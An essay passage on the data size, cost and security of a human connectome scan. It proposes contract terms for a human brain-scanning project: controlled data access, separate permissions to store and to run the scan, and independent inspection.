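A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Collins and colleagues estimate that imaging one at 18 nanometres would produce 205.7 exabytes of data, which would take $2.3 billion worth of disks to store at 2023 prices. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that proofreading it at the pace achieved on the human fragment would take about 300 billion hours. Schons guesses that a first human connectome would cost around $100 billion even with automatic proofreading. No ordinary donor could pay for that, so the terms would probably be an agreement between governments.

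The size of the images offers some protection against theft, but not for long. A human scan compressed 512-fold would take up about 400 petabytes, less than the raw scan of a mouse in the 2023 estimate. The finished wiring diagram would be far smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. Recording which two neurons each synapse joins takes about ten bytes, so the whole diagram would fit into one to ten petabytes. The security clause must protect this file at least as carefully as the images.

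Approved researchers should study data from a whole human brain by running their programs on a secure computer, and take away only results that the custodian has checked. The default should not be to release the data immediately or after a 12-month embargo, because the donor's privacy will still matter after a year. Small fragments can be shared more openly. Anyone can download the published cubic millimetre of human cortex, and Yang and colleagues used it to test their compression software.

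The contract should require separate permissions to store the scan and to run it, and should give the donor's representative a say when the project reaches a new stage. The examiner would have to check whether the scan is accurate and who uses it. If researchers ever made a model from the scan that could run, the examiner would also have to inspect how they treated it and would have the right to visit without notice.

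Some of the terms for a mouse project would apply unchanged to a human one. The human project could still publish its methods for measuring errors, its funders and the amounts they gave, and the number of access requests it refused. If it withheld these as well, outsiders should suspect that it was protecting something other than the brain donor.
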